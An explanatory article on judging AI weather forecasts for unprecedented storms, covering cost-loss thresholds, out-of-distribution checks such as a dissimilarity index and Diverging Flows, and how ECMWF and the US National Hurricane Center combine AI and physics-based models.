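Suppose a city can protect itself from a flood at a cost C, and that doing so prevents a loss L if the flood comes. If the probability of the flood is p, protection is worthwhile when

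p × L > C, or p > C/L

If acting costs €1 million and would prevent a €50 million loss, the city should act on any probability above 2%. The table shows what happens when the forecast probability is ten times too high or too low.

| True probability | Forecast probability | Decision | Expected cost | Expected cost of the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Do nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
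| 1% | 10% | Protect | €1 million | €0.5 million |

The forecast that was too low wastes €4 million on average, eight times as much as the one that was too high. The ratio depends on the costs, and frequent false alarms also do harm because people stop responding to them. But wherever protection is cheap compared with the disaster, a model whose forecasts stay too close to familiar weather makes the more expensive kind of error.

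The city can make this calculation only if the forecast gives a probability. *Forecasting overhead distribution line failures using weather data* (Sieminski and Donovan, 2022) describes a model, built for a Scottish electricity company, that predicts the probability of every possible number of power-line faults in a region. The company particularly wanted to know the chance of 14 or more faults, because its penalties depend heavily on such thresholds. When its costs change, the company can apply the new costs to the forecast without retraining the model.

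Some common scores give misses and false alarms equal weight, even though their costs differ. The US National Hurricane Center evaluates forecasts of rapid intensification with the critical success index, which is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. Suppose there are ten floods. One model predicts six, misses four and produces no false alarms. Another predicts nine, misses one and produces five false alarms. Both score 0.6, but at the costs above, the first model's users pay €206 million and the second's pay €64 million.

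### Precedents, withholding tests and a second model

A user can begin by searching the training data for events of the same kind that were at least as strong, as Sun and colleagues did for the Dubai storm. If there are any, the model could forecast the new event by translocation; otherwise it would have to extrapolate.

A withholding test gives more direct evidence, but it tests a model's design rather than the copy in daily use. Developers normally train the operational model on every storm they have, so testers must train another copy without the strong ones. Passing the test is evidence only for the kind of event tested, and FourCastNet's results may not apply to newer models such as the European centre's AIFS.

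Users can also compare the forecast with that of a physics-based model. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the two approaches produce different types of errors, which helps forecasters judge the range of possible outcomes. But the approaches are not fully independent. Beucler and colleagues point out that AI weather models generally get both their training data and their starting conditions from physics-based systems.

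Suppose each of two models misses 20% of extreme storms. If their misses were independent, both would miss 4% of these storms. If instead half of each model's misses came from errors in a shared starting state, which make both models fail together, and the rest were independent, both would miss about 11%. Agreement on a mild forecast would still be reassuring, but much less so than if all the misses were independent.

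When the models disagree, the physics-based one is not always right. Before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the American physics-based model, GFS, kept forecasting a turn out to sea that never happened. According to Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025*, its average error five days ahead was more than 500 miles.

But the city can act without deciding which model is right. If the AI model gives a 1% chance of a flood and the physics-based model gives 12%, weighting them equally gives a 6.5% chance, well above the city's 2% threshold. Even if the city gives the AI model nine times as much weight, the combined chance is 2.1%, so protection is still barely worthwhile.

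### Distance from the training data

The remaining check is whether the model's input is unusual. The simplest version compares each variable with its range in the training data. Sieminski and Donovan propose warning users when, for example, the forecast temperature is higher than any in the training data, and perhaps showing what the model would predict at a temperature within the known range. They also suggest multiplying variables and checking the product, which can reveal a new combination of familiar values. In Dubai, such a check would have flagged the northward flow of moisture even though neither the wind nor the humidity was unprecedented.

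Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, combine all the variables into one measure. They developed it for models that map things like soil or vegetation from scattered field samples. First they rescale each variable by its mean and spread in the training data. Then they multiply it by a weight w for its importance, which they measure by how much the model's error grows when they shuffle that variable's values. The distance between cases a and b is

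d(a, b) = √[(w₁a₁ − w₁b₁)² + (w₂a₂ − w₂b₂)² + …]

and the dissimilarity index of a new case is

DI = distance to the nearest training case / average distance between training cases

An index of 0 means that the training data contain an identical case. In one illustration, the new case is 2.46 units from the nearest training case, and training cases are on average 2.29 units from each other, so the index is 1.07.

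The model's "area of applicability" consists of all cases whose index is below a threshold. To set it, Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index for each training case, using only neighbours that were in a different group during cross-validation, in which a model repeatedly trains on some groups and predicts the one left out. The threshold is the value that 95% of the training cases stay below. (According to *waywiser* (2023), the version published in 2021 instead uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.)

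The method was tested on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, where the right answer was known everywhere. On average, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation estimate. In one example, with outcomes between 0 and 1, cross-validation estimated a typical error of 0.08, and the actual error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. The model was a random forest of 500 trees. Disagreement among the trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not match the pattern of the errors.

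The weights make the index useful for judging translocation. Suppose a new day in region A has an inflow of 25, and region B's data include a day with the same inflow. If the model ignores the region's name, shuffling the names doesn't change its forecasts, so the name gets a weight of zero. The index is then also zero, which is right because the model will apply region B's relation to the new day. If the model has learned a separate rule for each region, shuffling the names worsens its forecasts for region B's wettest days, so the name gets a positive weight and the new day counts as less familiar.

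The index has several weaknesses, most of which Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge:

- It considers only the nearest training case, so one isolated example counts as much as a dense cluster. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) addresses this by also counting the training cases within the threshold distance.
- A large distance shows that the model lacks evidence, not that its prediction is wrong. The relation may happen to continue unchanged.
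- Replacing a variable with its logarithm changes the distances but makes no difference to a random forest's predictions.
- The index cannot detect that an important variable is missing from the input.

It would also be hard to apply to a global weather model, which has millions of inputs rather than the 19 in the simulated tasks. Users would first have to choose a few relevant quantities, and a poor choice could make a dangerous storm look ordinary.

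### A generative model that flags unusual inputs

Tsakonas and colleagues build the check into the forecast model itself. Their method, Diverging Flows, works with flow-based generative models, which move random noise step by step to a forecast, guided by the current weather. Standard training favours nearly straight paths from noise to forecast, whether or not the input is valid. Diverging Flows trains the model to take a crooked path when the input is invalid.

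For this, the training program needs examples of invalid inputs. In the weather experiment it makes them by altering real inputs slightly, in whatever way most increases the model's error. It then penalises the model unless its steps for the altered input differ enough from the straight path in speed and direction. During a forecast, the program measures how crooked the path is:

S = sum over steps of the average of |x(t) − [(1 − t) x(0) + t x(1)]|

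Here x(0) is the noise, x(1) is the finished forecast, and t runs from 0 to 1. The expression in square brackets is where a straight path would be at time t, and the average is over all the numbers in the forecast. On a straight path, a number that goes from 0 to 10 is at 5 halfway. A value of 5.2 there adds 0.2 to the score, while a value of 9 adds 4.

The researchers set the warning threshold with conformal prediction. They score a separate set of valid inputs and choose a threshold that only a small share of the scores, such as 5%, exceed. New valid inputs should then trigger a warning at most about 5% of the time, if they resemble this set.

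The method was tested on six-hour forecasts of surface temperature from ERA5, with artificial hot spots added to historically cold regions. The table shows how well different scores separated the altered inputs from the real ones. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Separation of altered from real inputs |
|---|---|
| Standard model, likelihood of its output | 0.512 |
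| Standard model, crookedness of the path | 0.599 |
| Disagreement among three standard models | 0.863 |
| Diverging Flows | 0.991 |

With the 5% threshold, 1.6% of the altered inputs went undetected. Forecasts from real inputs were almost as accurate as the standard model's, and calculating the score added less than 1% to the computing time.

However, a gray swan may be much harder to detect than the hot spots, because they violated the laws of physics and a record storm does not. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on images of handwritten digits and tested whether it would flag other images. The separation was 0.96 to 0.99 for pictures of clothing but only 0.86 to 0.89 for Japanese characters, whose pen strokes resemble those of digits. An unprecedented cyclone is probably more like the Japanese characters, because it resembles ordinary cyclones in most respects.

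False warnings would also be common. A centre that runs four forecasts a day and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would get about 73 false warnings a year, and might see no gray swan in that time.

A more basic problem for any input check is that the starting state may be normal, as it was for the FourCastNet forecasts that began before the cyclones became strong. Checking every later step of the forecast would not have helped much, because the model never produced the unusual state and its storms mostly stayed within the familiar range.

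In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) use a diffusion model to estimate how likely an input and its prediction are to occur together. This likelihood correlated strongly with the prediction error on simulated physical systems, satellite images and brain scans. In principle, it could flag a mild forecast that does not fit its starting state. But if the diffusion model was trained on the same storms as the forecast model, it may also assign a high likelihood to a forecast that wrongly shows a storm weakening.

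Input checks are already useful for a more ordinary problem, which is a change in the system that produces the input data. ECMWF, the European centre, found that the first version of its AI ensemble did worse when it started from the output of an upgraded physics-based system. The data describing the weather had changed, although the weather itself was not unusual. The centre therefore fine-tuned a second version on data from the upgraded system and introduced the two together on 12 May 2026.

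### Three kinds of unprecedented event

How far these checks can justify relying on an AI forecast depends on what is new about the event.

| What is new | What an AI forecast can support | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| The place | Location, timing and approximate strength | Whether the same relations hold locally |
| The strength, compared with anywhere in the training data | The track, and a warning if the forecast is severe | That the event will be mild |
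| The mechanism | Little without other evidence | Whether the model's inputs even include the cause |

When an event is new to a region but has happened elsewhere, an AI forecast can be a main basis for decisions. The Dubai forecasts and the one-basin cyclone experiments support this. Users should still check that the earlier events arose in the same way, and should treat the forecast peak as probably too low, especially if the model gives a single smooth forecast. If a physics-based model agrees, there is little reason to wait for more evidence before taking cheap precautions.

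When an event is stronger than any in the global training data, some parts of an AI forecast deserve more trust than others. FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones still predicted the tracks of such storms well, but not their intensity. For such an event, users should take intensity from a physics-based model with a fine enough grid, and should not be reassured by a mild AI forecast.

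The deterministic AI models in the record studies usually predicted milder conditions than occurred. If a model with this tendency forecasts something extreme, the warning deserves attention, even though the exact figure may be wrong.

A forecast is hardest to judge when the event involves a new mechanism, because the usual checks can fail. If people cooled the Earth by reflecting sunlight, the inputs to a model that receives only ocean temperatures would resemble its training data, and a search of past weather would find many similar years, even though the cause of the new conditions would be missing from the data. A physics-based model can help only if its equations include the process. Otherwise, its agreement with the AI model adds little reason to trust the forecast.

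### How the European centre uses both systems

ECMWF put the ensemble version of AIFS into operation on 1 July 2025, alongside its physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). AIFS makes 51 forecasts at a time and takes its starting state from the physics-based system.

Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS beat the physics-based system on most variables, with medium-range forecast errors typically 5% to 15% smaller. Its rain forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. It also located tropical cyclones much more accurately but underestimated their strength. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* adds that the physics-based system, which has a grid spacing of 9 kilometres compared with 31 for AIFS, "remains indispensable" for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth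 system.

The centre is also trying to correct AIFS's underestimates of cyclone intensity. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a second system on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict AIFS's intensity errors from its forecasts, then tested it on storms from 2025. The correction reduced the average underestimate of wind speed from almost 29 knots to about 2 knots (a knot is 1.85 kilometres per hour). For storms that intensified rapidly, the typical error fell from around 70 knots to 23.

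This shows that a forecast with a large but regular error can still be useful. But the correction was also trained on past storms, and part of it uses decision trees, which cannot continue a trend beyond their training data, so it may be too small for a storm stronger than any in that data. Maier-Gerber and colleagues note that every system they compared still underestimated the peaks of some rapidly intensifying storms.

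### How the US National Hurricane Center uses them

The National Hurricane Center first used AI weather models in its real-time forecasts in 2025. Its forecasters compare them with physics-based and statistical models and then issue an official forecast. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average errors for the 2025 Atlantic season, which had three Category 5 hurricanes. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each) and wind errors in knots.

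| | Official forecast | Google DeepMind | European physics-based model | American physics-based model (GFS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track, 2 days ahead | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 78.9 |
| Track, 5 days ahead | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 362.3 |
| Wind, 2 days ahead | 13.1 | 12.3 | 24.3 | 20.2 |
| Wind, 5 days ahead | 20.4 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 32.2 |

DeepMind's model was slightly better than the official forecast two days ahead and slightly worse five days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, its five-day track error was 87 nautical miles, compared with 112 for the official forecast. Physics-based models designed for hurricanes predicted wind better than the global models in the table. Five days ahead in the eastern Pacific, the best hurricane model had a wind error of 12.0 knots, compared with 16.7 for DeepMind's.

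The official forecasts were also better than the models at detecting rapid intensification. That comparison covers 2023 to 2025, but DeepMind's model was available for only part of the 2025 season, so the results do not show that human forecasters detect it better than the newest AI.

DeepMind's lead in track forecasts has since grown. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than the official forecasts in the Atlantic and Pacific basins. Using storms from 2023 and 2024, Google DeepMind (2026) calculates that its cyclone model forecasts track, intensity and wind structure with, on average, over a day more lead time than other leading models. DeepMind trained the model on observations of nearly 5,000 historical storms as well as global weather data, which should help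 it avoid reproducing the overly weak cyclones in ERA5.

### How much more to rely on AI

These results make a strong case for relying more on AI, including in dangerous weather. Hogsett says the AI models identified Hurricane Melissa's likely track and intensity very early. Slides from NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, rank DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa level with or slightly ahead of the official ones and well ahead of every other individual model. A forecaster who ignored AI because the storm was extreme would have lost the best individual model for its track. AI ensembles also beat the physics-based ensemble on heat records at weather stations, so always preferring physics-based models when a local record might be broken would often make forecasts worse.

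AI models also take little enough computing power that forecasters can run them a very large number of times. Hogsett expects forecasters may soon have thousands of possible outcomes for each storm. This would help them estimate small probabilities, as the city in the example needs to do. But running a model more times cannot reveal an outcome that the model is unable to produce.

One reason for caution is that a single season of good forecasts proves little. Melissa was exceptional, but the training data included other very strong hurricanes, so forecasting it did not test extrapolation beyond the global record. Even a perfect record on rare storms would leave room for doubt, because a model that misses 14% of such storms has about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right, assuming that they are independent.

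Beucler and colleagues warn that if physics-based modelling deteriorates, so will the data, starting conditions and benchmarks on which AI weather models rely. Without physics-based models, forecasters would also lose their main way to check whether a mild AI forecast is right. The verification results support using AI as the leading guide to cyclone tracks and most everyday weather, but they give no reason to stop running a physics-based model for storms unlike any in the AI models' training data.
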